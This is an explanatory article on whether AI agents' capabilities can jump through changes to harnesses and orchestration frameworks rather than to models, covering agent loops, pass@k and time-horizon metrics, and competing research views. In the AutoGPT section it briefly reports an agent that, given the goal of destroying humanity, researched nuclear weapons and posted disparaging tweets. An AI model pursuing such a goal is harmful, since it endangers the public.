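# Capability jumps in AI agents built from model APIs and orchestration frameworks

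## How an agent is assembled, and what counts as a jump

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action and receives the result, repeating until it stops. The model only takes in and produces text, so other software has to carry out what the text describes. That software is the harness (many writers say "scaffold"), which is everything around the model that makes it an agent: prompts, tools, memory, loop and checks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness.

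Most builders use a model through an API, which is paid remote access. The provider keeps the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) on its servers, and a customer with a key sends text and gets text back. The harness usually runs on the customer's side. Because the model and harness only exchange text, a builder can replace either one without changing the other. Researchers disagree about how much, and how suddenly, such a replacement can raise an agent's capability.

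### One bug, followed through the loop

Suppose a user opens a folder of code and types, "The invoice program crashes on 29 February. Fix it." *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most other coding agents work in much the same way.

The harness begins by building a prompt. In Codex, the prompt contains general instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user, the current folder, and finally the user's request. A tool is an action the model can request and other software carries out. The most important tool in Codex is a shell, which runs commands on the computer. Others update a written plan or search the web. The harness then sends the whole prompt to the API.

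The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the run, or a request for a tool. For the invoice bug, it might request a run of the program's tests. The harness runs them, appends the output (such as an error message and a line number) to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model now has the error in its input and can request the faulty file, then an edit, then another test run.

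Codex resends the conversation with every request, so the prompt grows at each step and the total text sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Bolin's remedy for the repeated computation is caching, which reuses earlier results for the unchanged part of the prompt. Even with caching, an agent that makes hundreds of tool requests can fill the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can handle in one call. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version. This is one form of memory, the part of a harness that determines what information stays available during the work; saved notes and files are another. If the shortened history omits a fix that has already failed, the agent may well try it again.

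The check can be set up in several ways. The model can request the tests itself, the harness can require a passing run before accepting the work, or a second model call can review the edit. Anthropic's developer guide, *Building effective agents*, describes the last arrangement as a loop in which one call writes and another critiques. It also mentions stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of rounds, for runs that do not end on their own. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on bug repair and stopped each run after 250 steps or six hours, and any single command after three minutes.

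For a larger job, an agent may start a subagent, which is a separate model run that handles one part of the task. In the harness that Hu and colleagues built, a subagent starts with an empty history, works in the same folder with a restricted set of tools, and returns a structured report. It cannot start subagents of its own. For the invoice bug, a subagent might look for other code that mishandles leap years while the main agent fixes the crash.

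Guo and colleagues sort all this machinery into six parts:

| Part of the harness | Its job in the invoice repair |
|---|---|
| Observation interface | Turns test output and file contents into text the model can use |
| Context manager | Selects what goes into each prompt, and shortens it |
| Control loop | Makes the next call, retries, delegates, stops |
| Action interface | Turns a tool request into a command that runs |
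| State store | Keeps the history, the plan and the edited files |
| Verification and governance | Runs tests, limits access, asks the user for approval |

An orchestration framework is a reusable library for building harnesses and connecting several model calls or agents. It supplies code for calling models, defining tools and passing work along, so builders don't have to write these parts from scratch. Builders can also work without a framework. Anthropic advises developers to start by calling the API directly, because many designs take only a few lines of code and a framework can hide the prompts from the person debugging them. According to the PyPI page for *mini-swe-agent*, a free bug-fixing harness, its core takes about 100 lines of Python, has a shell as its only tool and runs with practically any model.

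### Three changes a builder can make

Swapping the model is often the easiest change. In mini-swe-agent the model's name is one setting, and Codex lets users redirect its requests to any service that implements the same interface. The builder doesn't have to train anything but does need access to the new model. If the model is behind an API, the provider can grant or withdraw that access. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so access to it doesn't depend on a provider.

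Adding or changing tools requires no model training and no permission from the model's developer. A Codex user can connect a new tool by editing a configuration file, and the tool's description then appears in the prompt alongside those of the built-in tools. The Codex sandbox, which restricts what commands can access, covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Bolin notes that tools the user connects from outside have to enforce their own limits.

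Builders can also freely change the architecture, meaning the order, number and purpose of the model calls. For the invoice bug, a builder might add a planning step that keeps a to-do list, or a checker that reviews each edit. The builder might also run five attempts in parallel and keep one that passes the tests, or have a coordinating agent split the job among several workers. These changes leave the model's weights the same but send the provider a different sequence of requests. The provider can still refuse some requests or close the account, but the builder doesn't need its permission to change the architecture.

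Training the model further requires its weights or a provider that sells training as a service. The model and harness are also less separate than the formula ⟨M, H⟩ suggests. In Codex, for example, the API provider supplies part of the toolset, the web search tool. Guo and colleagues also describe a newer practice in which developers train the model itself to plan, use tools and recover from errors. A builder who switches to such a model gets some of the functions the old harness performed, which makes it harder to tell whether the model or the harness produced a gain.

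### From ReAct to developers' own agents

An influential early version of the loop, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), dates from October 2022. It prompted PaLM-540B, a Google model, with a few worked examples in which a person alternated written thoughts with actions, without changing the model's weights in the main experiments. For factual questions, the model could search for a Wikipedia article, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the method beat systems trained on many examples by 34 percentage points. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on more than one Wikipedia passage, it got 27.4% right, slightly less than the 29.4% that the same model reached by reasoning without tools. One frequent failure was that the model repeated the same thought and action over and over.

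Researchers soon disputed the cause of the gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes success in tasks such as ALFWorld to a close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task to be solved, rather than to alternating thoughts with actions. The examples and the loop of thoughts and actions are both part of the harness, so the score did rise without any change to the model. But if the paper is right, a builder who copied the loop to a task with less similar examples should have expected a smaller gain.

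AutoGPT brought the idea to a mass audience. Toran Bruce Richards released it as free software on March 30, 2023, weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It split a user's goal into subtasks, browsed the web, saved files and carried on without further instructions. People could run it with a paid OpenAI account, and it became the top trending project on GitHub. One user gave an agent built on it the goal of destroying humanity, and the agent reportedly researched nuclear weapons and posted disparaging tweets about people. Ordinary users mostly found that AutoGPT kept getting stuck and repeating subtasks it had already tried, and each repetition cost money. Developers blamed this on its poor record of what it had done.

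Connecting tools remained laborious until late 2024, because every pairing of an application with a data source needed its own connector. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) announced an open standard, MCP, to replace these connectors. Ten applications and twenty data sources could need 200 separate connectors, but with a common protocol each application and each source implements it once, for a total of 30 implementations. The launch included ready-made connections to Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a browser-control program.

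From 2025, model developers also sold complete agents. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* introduced a command-line coding agent in February as a limited preview, and OpenAI followed in April with the command-line version of Codex, whose code is public. Meanwhile, independent harnesses became smaller. The mini-swe-agent team had put a lot of work into special tools and interfaces for an earlier agent in 2024, but a year later, with more capable models, it considered much of that unnecessary.

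### Pass@1, pass@k and time horizon

Whether an agent's improvement is sudden depends on the metric. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, the share of tasks an agent solves with one attempt each. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which a model attempts one problem 200 times and passes the tests 50 times. Pass@1 is 50/200, or 0.25. The chance that ten attempts all fail is about 0.75 to the tenth power, or 0.056, so pass@10 is about 0.94.

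That shortcut comes out slightly too low on average when the success rate is itself an estimate from a limited sample, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out. The unbiased method takes all the groups of k that one could draw from the n attempts and works out what fraction of them contain no success. With c for the number of attempts that passed:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

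For the example, this gives 0.948, while the shortcut gives 0.944. The difference is trivial with 200 attempts but can matter with a dozen. Pass@k also counts a task as solved if any attempt is correct, so in practice a user benefits only if they can identify a correct attempt. In bug fixing, they can often use the program's tests to do this, but many other tasks offer no way to do it.

Time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, rather than the share it solves. It is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the agent succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. The standard series of these measurements is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long a human expert takes on each of more than a hundred software tasks, runs the agent six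 times on each, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is where the curve crosses 50%. For example, a hypothetical agent that completes 90% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 10% of 16-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of two hours. Its 80% horizon, read off the same curve (with task length on a logarithmic scale), is about 32 minutes. Both horizons are measured in human working time, and the agent is typically several times faster than the human on tasks it completes.

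An agent with a two-hour horizon can succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. METR tested an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and varied on the rest. Retrying helps only with the tasks on which it varied. If it solves those half the time, pass@1 is 50%, and pass@k levels off near 67% as k grows. That limit assumes the agent would never solve the tasks it always failed, which six runs can't fully establish. Using the shortcut with a 50% success rate would give 98% after six tries.

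### A jump, measured against a trend

A capability jump is an increase in what a system can do that follows a change to one component and is large compared with the earlier trend. The trend matters because agents improve all the time. METR finds that an exponential curve fits the growth of time horizons much better than a straight line, so it is natural to compare horizons by their ratio. An extra two hours is a much larger gain for an agent with a one-hour horizon than for one with a ten-hour horizon.

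As a hypothetical example, if the best agents have a two-hour horizon that doubles every six months, the trend predicts a horizon of about two hours and 15 minutes after one month. If a new harness appears during that month and the best agent reaches two and a half hours, it is roughly one month ahead of the trend, which is easily within measurement error. If it reaches eight hours, that is two doublings, or a year of progress in one month, which is clearly a jump. There is no agreed cut-off between the two cases. The choice of measure also matters, because a small gain in the reliability of each step can produce a large gain in reliability over a long task. METR regards readings above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so a jump from 20 hours to 80 could not be measured well on this scale.

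It also matters whose capability has jumped. Suppose a small firm's agent runs on an old model and solves 20% of the bugs it receives. The firm switches to the newest model, and overnight the figure rises to 75%. That is a jump for the firm, but the best agent anywhere has not changed, because other people were already running the new model. This is diffusion, the spread of a capability from the few who first had it to many others. A new architecture that let an existing model do what no agent had done before would be a different kind of event. A developer that tested its model thoroughly before release might have foreseen what the firm's agent can do, but would have had much less reason to foresee the new architecture's results.

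To tell which component caused a rise, one has to hold the others constant. The main leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks that human annotators checked, accepts any system, so a new record may come from the model or the harness. The organizers therefore keep a separate ranking in which every model runs in mini-swe-agent. A fixed-model comparison does the reverse, changing the harness while keeping the model and tasks the same. Using scores from the main leaderboard, Hu and colleagues put the gap between the best and worst harness for one model at 19.4 percentage points, not far from the 22.8 points between Claude models in one harness. That gap shows that harnesses matter, but it does not show a jump, because the worst harness on a leaderboard does not represent a trend. METR's series does not separate the effects of model and harness either, because METR chooses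 a suitable harness for each model it tests.

### Three views

Some people think composition creates capability, so a model, some tools and a loop can together do things that none of them could do separately, and the next combination may surprise everyone. Others think the model sets the limit, so a harness only brings out what training has already put into the weights, and large jumps require new models. A third view is that networks of agents could cross a threshold and do things that no single member can, even if no member improves. People who hold these views disagree about how much a new harness changes the score of the same model, whether that effect shrinks as models get better, and whether a better harness adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They also have different expectations about who can obtain the gains, and about whether a model that is safe when tested alone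 stays safe inside a larger system that its developer has never seen.

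## The view that composition creates capability

A language model can't repair the invoice program on its own, because other software has to open the file, make the edit and run the tests. People who think composition creates capability therefore attribute the ability to fix bugs, or the lack of it, to the assembled system. They think a question about what the model can do has no definite answer until someone specifies the rest of the system.

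A system can do something that the model inside it can't, even when the harness contributes only bookkeeping. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for this, which is a reason to doubt that all the difficult work happens in the model. Suppose the task is to find out whether it is possible to drive from one junction to another on a map of one-way streets. A transformer (the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models) with a fixed number of layers can't do this for every map in one pass. With a harness, each model call only has to look up whether a street leads directly from one junction to another. The harness keeps a list of the junctions it has reached and makes further calls about the streets leading out of them, until it reaches the destination or runs out of streets.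 With N junctions, that takes at most N² calls.

The proof rests on a widely believed but unproven conjecture in complexity theory, $\mathsf{NL} \not\subseteq \mathsf{TC}^0$ (roughly, that some path-finding problems are too hard for constant-depth circuits). The result still holds if the model writes a few intermediate steps, as long as their number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. It doesn't cover models that reason at length before answering, as many current ones do.

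Gai and colleagues also tested whether training could give a model the harness's advantage without the harness. They used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on competition mathematics. In their largest harness, 64 calls each proposed a solution and 21 more merged the proposals four at a time until one remained. This got 43.6% of the problems right, compared with about 31% for a single call. They then trained the same model on transcripts of such runs to produce the whole process in one call, and its score levelled off near 36%. But a 4-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored higher than the harness. When they built a similar harness around a 4-billion-parameter model specialized in proofs, no version with seven calls or fewer gave a clear gain, although one with 40 calls did. Training the small model didn't reproduce the harness's full gain, but the size of that gain seems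 to depend heavily on which model the harness uses.

### Where the extra ability comes from

Composition can add capability in at least five ways: the system can look up information the model lacks, act and observe the results, store state outside the context window, split a task into parts, or generate several answers and select one. Many of the early examples come from a review by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*.

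A model has only the information in its weights and its prompt, so a search tool or database can supply facts it would otherwise have to guess. In one experiment in the review, models could look up similar passages in a text database while predicting the next word. On a set of Wikipedia text, a model with 172 million parameters and the database outperformed one with 7.5 billion parameters and no database. On two other test sets, the database made almost no difference. Another team trained a model to use several tools, including a translation system, but the model's translations didn't improve significantly. Access to information helps when a lack of information limits the model's performance, but often something else limits it.

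Acting produces information that didn't exist beforehand. Nobody knows whether an edit breaks another part of the invoice program until something runs the tests. The Reflexion agent gives GPT-4 its previous action and the outcome, prompts it to write down what could have gone better, and adds that text to the prompt for the next attempt. This significantly improved GPT-4's results on reasoning and programming tasks. Tools also let a system act in the physical world, which no model can do on its own, however skilled. One group connected GPT-4 to web search, technical documentation and a laboratory robot, and the system planned and ran chemistry experiments from a single instruction and detected failures in its own code.

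An agent that stores state outside the context window can continue a computation without carrying all of it in the prompt. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, using arithmetic expressions of 1 to 30 operators. Their agent keeps the expression in a memory. One model call picks the next operation, simple code fetches the two numbers, another model call computes the result, and code writes it back. The code does no arithmetic and gives no hints. At 30 operators, the agent beat a single call by 18 to 35 percentage points across three models, even though the single call could reason in writing. On short expressions, the agent sometimes did no better than the single call, or did worse, because every additional step can fail. For GLM4.5-air, one of the three models, switching from the single call to the agent reduced mathematical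 failures from 341 to 126 but increased failures of format or length from 11 to 90. Total accuracy rose from 73% to 83%.

Qiao and colleagues also prove that an agent with memory and simple tools can carry out any computation that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can, while a single transformer with finite precision can't. This result is not about commercial models.

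The proof concerns inputs of unlimited length and constructs a transformer that performs every step without error, whereas real models make mistakes. Other theorists have proved that single transformers are Turing complete under different assumptions.

Splitting a task makes each part easier and can multiply the number of candidate solutions. In Parsel, a model outlines a program as a set of functions, then writes several versions of each function, and ordinary code searches for a combination that passes the tests. With four functions and ten versions of each, the model writes 40 pieces, which combine into 10,000 possible programs. Parsel solved 25.5% of a set of programming problems on which the AlphaCode and Codex models had solved at most 14.5%. Without tests to filter the combinations, splitting can easily make the result less reliable. If each of four parts is independently right 90%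 of the time and the whole needs all four, the whole is right only 66% of the time.

### Five tries and a checker

Generating several answers and selecting one is the easiest mechanism to analyse. Suppose a model solves a task 30% of the time. If it makes five independent attempts and a perfect checker always recognizes a correct answer, the pass@k shortcut gives the system's chance of success:

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

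This takes five model calls and a short program, and the model is as good as before. But the 83% figure depends on both assumptions, and neither usually holds.

Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer but also 20% of wrong ones, and the system returns the first answer that passes. Each attempt then has a 30% chance of producing a correct answer, a 14% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes, and a 56% chance of producing a rejected one. Within five attempts, the system returns a correct answer 64% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. Even with unlimited attempts, it would return a correct answer at most 68% of the time (0.30/0.44).

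Repeated attempts also tend to fail on the same tasks. The GPT-5 agent, for example, failed some of METR's tasks every time. Suppose the 30% success rate is an average over two equally common kinds of task, one where the system succeeds 60% of the time and one where it never does. Even with a perfect checker, the system then solves only 49% of tasks within five attempts, and more attempts can't raise that above 50%.

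| Assumptions, five attempts | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker, independent attempts | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Checker accepts 20% of wrong answers | 64% | 30% | 6% |
| Half the tasks out of reach, perfect checker | 49% | 0% | 51% |
| Half the tasks out of reach, checker accepts 20% of wrong answers | 44% | 39% | 17% |

When the two problems occur together, extra attempts can do harm. The tasks still unanswered after a few tries are mostly the impossible ones, so later attempts mainly give the checker more chances to accept a wrong answer. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts in this example is two. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports the same pattern in a model of code generation with imperfect tests, where the expected value peaks after very few attempts and then declines.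 When a wrong answer did ten times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number was zero for almost all the models.

Where there are no tests, builders use a majority vote or a second model that scores the answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) compared these methods with a perfect checker and found that voting and scoring don't always improve as the number of samples grows. For some problems, the correct answer appears in 1% of samples or fewer. At 1%, a hundred independent samples would contain at least one correct answer about 63% of the time, but a majority vote would almost never pick it.

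Selection can still improve results greatly where answers are easy to check. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, filtered its candidate programs with the example tests in each problem statement. With a million samples per problem, its 300-million-parameter model outperformed a 9-billion-parameter version limited to a thousand samples. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train.

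### Converting gains into training compute

That comparison illustrates the method of their review, the first systematic statement of the case for composition. They divide what they call "post-training enhancements" into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that structure the work of one or more model calls), ways of choosing among solutions, and better data for further training. These types include more than changes to a harness. The data enhancements and several of the tool enhancements changed the model's weights, so a customer with only an API key couldn't have reproduced all of the enhancements.

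Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a reading test may represent different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert the improvement from each enhancement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement without the enhancement. If a model trained with compute C reaches a score with the enhancement, and a model without it would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

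One of their conversions concerns a verifier, a model trained to judge solutions to mathematics problems. Judging each step of a solution during the verifier's training, instead of only the final answer, raised the score by about 8 points. In the same experiments, a larger model with about 200 times the pre-training compute scored 72% where the smaller one scored 52%, a difference of 20 points. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then 8 points correspond to 8/20 of the way to a 200-fold increase on that scale:

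$$200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

The enhancement was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute about eightfold. In most cases, the review instead gives a lower bound, based on a small enhanced model that outperforms a larger model without the enhancement.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a web browser | Over 13x | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
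| Putting solved examples in the prompt | Over 26x on one benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50x |
| Agent that searches a tree of possible actions | Over 10x | None | About 80x |
| Verifier that picks from 100 solutions | Over 26x | About 0.05% | 200x |
| Further training on cleaned scientific text | About 5x in science, over 67x in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains in the survey exceeded 5x, and some exceeded 20x. Achieving them usually required a one-time use of less than 1% of the original training compute, but the compute needed for each later use varied much more. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeated the main finding and suggested that policy may need to anticipate such improvements.

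The individual numbers are weak evidence, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. They ran no experiments and relied on results from papers whose authors had reasons to choose flattering benchmarks. A gain on one benchmark also doesn't mean the model is better in general, since extra training compute usually helps with many tasks and a tool such as a calculator doesn't. For chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, they first estimated gains above 9x on many benchmarks. When they recalculated using models that had probably received more adequate training for their size, most estimates fell to between 1.2x and 2x. One curve fit gave a gain of 1.2 million, which they considered implausible.

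The measure also cannot be applied where the case for composition seems strongest. If no model can operate a laboratory robot on its own, no amount of training compute gives an equivalent improvement, and the ratio has no meaning. This is why the review gives no figure for many agent systems.

Gai and colleagues, Qiao and colleagues, and others have since run the controlled experiments that the review lacked. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had models write harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini and compared its performance with and without them on 3,900 test items. The best harness produced a very large improvement, and harnesses written by stronger models did much better than those GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself. But the best harnesses worked partly by turning regularities in the benchmark into explicit code, including deterministic solvers. Although the assembled system could solve more of those items,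 much of that added ability may be useless on a task with a different structure.

### The harness as the binding constraint

A more recent argument drops the comparison with training compute and asks which component limits an agent's performance. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, defend what they call the Binding Constraint Thesis: on long tasks, and among frontier models of similar capability, the choice of harness often affects the score at least as much as the choice of model. If B(M, H) is the score of model M in harness H, the variation in scores divides into three parts:

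$$\mathrm{Var}(B) = \mathrm{Var}_M\big[\mathbb{E}_H B\big] + \mathrm{Var}_H\big[\mathbb{E}_M B\big] + \text{interaction}$$

The first term measures how much models differ, averaged over harnesses, and the second measures how much harnesses differ, averaged over models. The interaction term covers cases in which a harness helps one model more than another. If the thesis is right, the last two terms together should be larger than the first.

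Their explanation comes from control theory. The model sees only what the harness puts into each prompt, so they call it open-loop, meaning it has no feedback of its own, and they call the harness the controller that closes the loop. Three properties of the controller matter over a long task. Stability means the agent doesn't, on average, move further from its goal. Context drift is the loss of relevant information from the prompt, as when the invoice program's original error message disappears from a shortened history. Control lag is the number of steps between an error and the arrival of a correction. For example, if a mistyped test command fails and the harness passes on only an empty result, the agent may make six more edits before anything in the prompt shows that no test ran.

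This explains why a modest change to a harness can matter so much, but Zhang and colleagues overstate the point when they write that no better model can compensate for missing feedback. Although a model can't respond to an error message that never reaches its prompt, it can treat an empty test result as suspicious and request another run, and a better model will presumably do that more often. So some of the control they attribute to the harness also depends on the model.

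In their own experiment, with three models and three harnesses on bug-fixing tasks, the variance between harnesses was on average 7.8 times the variance between models. They don't claim that this ratio is universal, and it couldn't be. They chose models within a point of one another on a coding leaderboard and harnesses that ranged from minimal to elaborate, and a wider range of models or a narrower range of harnesses would have lowered the ratio. The thesis is still testable, since it would be wrong if models of similar capability differed more on long tasks than a reasonable selection of harnesses did. They conclude that developers should disclose the harness behind every published score.

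### Large, cheap and sudden gains for outsiders

If composition creates capability, a model's abilities aren't fixed when training ends. Someone without access to the weights could greatly improve the results from a model that has been on sale for months by finding a better arrangement of calls and tools. Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026) even claim, in *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis*, that existing models are already good enough for the next leap in capabilities. Their hypothesis also fits the view that the model sets the limit, because they take the ability to be already present in the model but badly used.

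The improvements should be cheap to find. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of around $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, while Zhang and colleagues report a total cost of $215.79 for their grid of models and harnesses, using the providers' ordinary APIs. The second figure excludes the labour of designing the harnesses. An agent that makes 80 times as many calls is also expensive to run for millions of users, but that cost may hardly matter to someone who wants to do one difficult thing once.

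These gains could also arrive suddenly. A new harness is software that requires no long training run and that others can copy in minutes. Combining techniques might produce larger jumps. If two enhancements each worth a factor of five multiplied perfectly, together they would be worth a factor of 25. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns, though they had too little data to measure them. They also found that some enhancements do little until a model is large enough to use them. A harness that failed with last year's model may therefore start working when a builder switches to a new model by changing one setting.

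The view also makes the riskier prediction that an older model in an excellent harness should sometimes beat a newer model in a plain one. In an early case from the review, GPT-3.5 in a harness that searched a tree of possible actions outperformed GPT-4 prompted with a few examples on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The GPT-3.5 harness used about 80 times the usual computation per problem.

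## The view that the model sets the limit

People who think the model sets the limit are less impressed by GPT-3.5's win over GPT-4. The harness searched among candidate programs, but GPT-3.5 wrote all of them, so it could already write correct ones, and the extra computation made it more likely to produce one. This is elicitation, which means getting a model to show abilities it already has, more often or more reliably. People who hold this view accept that a model can't do much without a harness, but they expect real jumps to come only from new models.

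McAteer (2026) writes in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* that "a loop doesn't add capability to a model." He thinks a loop amplifies whatever capability the model has, and that below some threshold it amplifies errors. Errors compound over the steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82% of such tasks. McAteer attributes AutoGPT's failures in 2023 to giving the models of the day assignments they had no realistic chance of completing. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, made a similar point in an interview quoted in a Japanese commentary (Iwasawa, 2025). He said that pretrained models need a certain level of capability before they really benefit from thinking for longer.

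The 36% figure somewhat understates what harnesses can do, because it is calculated as if any wrong step made the whole task fail. If a test catches each wrong step and the agent gets one independent retry per step, its reliability per step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and the old model finishes about 95% of the tasks. The view is therefore more plausible where no such test exists and the model has to detect its own mistakes.

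### Training in what the harness used to supply

An early harness for the invoice bug might have included instructions to make a plan, rerun the tests after each edit and record what had gone wrong. Reinforcement learning can make those instructions unnecessary. The developer has the model attempt a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely. Attempts that include a test run presumably fix more bugs, so after training on enough tasks the model runs the tests without being told to.

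OpenAI trained codex-1 in this way in 2025, on real coding tasks in various environments. It later trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to continue working across several context windows by shortening its history, which the harness had done before. *The best way to define a harness is as a "situated agent"* (Breunig, 2026) says that Meta trained its Muse Spark model to know its harness. Breunig thinks other developers do much the same without writing about it.

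Engineers can then delete the parts of the harness that the model no longer needs. McAteer describes a repeating cycle in which developers train a model, the model takes over part of the harness's work, and engineers remove that part. His main example is a remark by Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic that the Claude Code team had recently deleted 80% of the product's system prompt (its standing instructions to the model). Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says in the interview *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny* that no part of the current program existed six months earlier. He also suggests that users might not need its planning mode in another month.

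These remarks are weaker evidence than an experiment because they come from people describing their own product. Engineers can keep rewriting a harness without making it smaller, and some of the text they deleted may never have helped. To show absorption, someone would have to run an older and a newer model with and without the deleted instructions and find that removing them made only the older model worse.

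Nobody in this debate disputes that there are also parts of a harness a model can't absorb. A model can learn when to request a test run, but other software still has to run the tests. McAteer also excludes permissions, because a model that enforced its own would in effect be unrestricted. Breunig expects work on harnesses to continue because switching is hard once a company has built its policies and its teams' settings into one. The difficulty of switching doesn't make the agent any better at fixing bugs, so Breunig's prediction is compatible with the view that the model sets the limit.

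Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* reports a result that is harder to reconcile with this view. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored far lower in Claude Code than in a custom harness. Developers fit their models to particular harnesses during training, so one would expect Anthropic's model to do best in Anthropic's own harness. At least for that model, training had not removed the benefit of a better outside harness.

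### Ten to twenty percent, or the next model

In the notes *Scaffolding is tech debt against the next model*, Cherny describes a constant trade-off. His team can do engineering work now that extends capability by maybe 10–20% in some domain, or it can wait for the next model. Waiting might be better if, as in the earlier hypothetical, time horizons double every six months. A harness that lengthened the horizon by 20% would then match the gain from about seven weeks of waiting, and one that lengthened it by 10% would match less than four. Cherny didn't state his figure in terms of horizons, so this only illustrates the reasoning.

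It is often hard to tell afterwards which component caused a jump. Around Christmas 2025, many engineers noticed that agents had become much more useful. Lukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer, called it a "big jump" but found the cause hard to identify because the harness, the later stages of training and the pretrained models had all changed. McAteer credits both the model and the harness, which is a weaker claim than his line about loops.

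### How much ability lies unused

Even if harnesses only bring out abilities that models already have, they could still cause jumps. If much of a model's ability is unused, a new harness could bring out a lot of it at once. People who expect jumps to come only from new models must therefore also believe that existing agents already use most of what their models can do.

The usual word for the unused part is "overhang". Jones, in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, used it for a situation in which people have long been able to build transformative AI without realizing it, so that the eventual system is much more capable than anyone expected. In March 2023, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applied a narrower sense of the word to a single model, writing that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent of what GPT-4 could do (quoted in Willison, 2023).

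Alfour (2025), in *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*, argued on the forum LessWrong that models normally have an overhang of unused ability. When OpenAI released GPT-3, most of the capabilities people have since found in it were unknown. Companies now move on to the next model before they understand the current one, so the newest models should have a lot of unused ability too. Alfour thinks this is a problem for safety policies that require action once a model reaches a certain level of capability, because the model may be well past that level by the time a test detects it. He also thinks people tend to treat unknowns as if they didn't exist, and so consistently underestimate the overhang.

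The commenter who replied in most detail thought the gap was the same size as after GPT-4's release, or smaller. Reinforcement learning has since brought out much of the ability that was easy to reach, and the commenter saw good reason to expect it to work decently on the kinds of tasks developers train on. Spending about as much as a human's wages, or far more, on computation at the time of use might yield the capabilities of models 6 to 12 months in the future. The commenter saw limited room for improvement even there, because GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting was already fairly expensive and probably not a terrible use of computation. Another participant objected that a use of computation can be reasonable and still be far from the best one.

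A gain of six to twelve months is also a large concession. With a six-month doubling time, it would make the horizon two to four times as long, and a fourfold increase within a month would clearly count as a jump by the standard set out earlier. The commenter noted that the high cost would make this somewhat impractical.

When pressed for examples of what current models could do with better elicitation, Alfour listed methods such as prompting, further training and better harnesses, but no specific task. He argued that people will know much more about using these models in three years, just as they had learned a lot in the previous three. His critic reported seeing models fail from what looked like a lack of intelligence, such as being unable to fix difficult bugs or follow unfamiliar code with complicated logic. The critic added that a perfect prompt for one task often contains human work,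 so the model deserves less of the credit. Another commenter suggested that a better test would be whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could perform at today's level with maximum elicitation.

Alfour also claimed that Cursor and Claude Code are much better at coding than the models alone, mainly because of their harnesses, and cited the products' existence as evidence. A reply pointed out that Claude 4 Opus scored 67% on SWE-bench with only a shell, compared with 74% for the higher result. Critics of his view also cited METR's work, including an experiment that ran agents on several versions of GPT-4, from the raw pretrained model to the June 2023 update (METR, 2024). By their account, OpenAI's further training improved results far more than METR's own efforts did. One critic accepted that reasoning models had revealed another kind of overhang, since the pretrained models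 could do more than anyone had got out of them. But further training brought that ability out, and API customers usually can't do that training themselves.

### Can trained tasks bound the gap?

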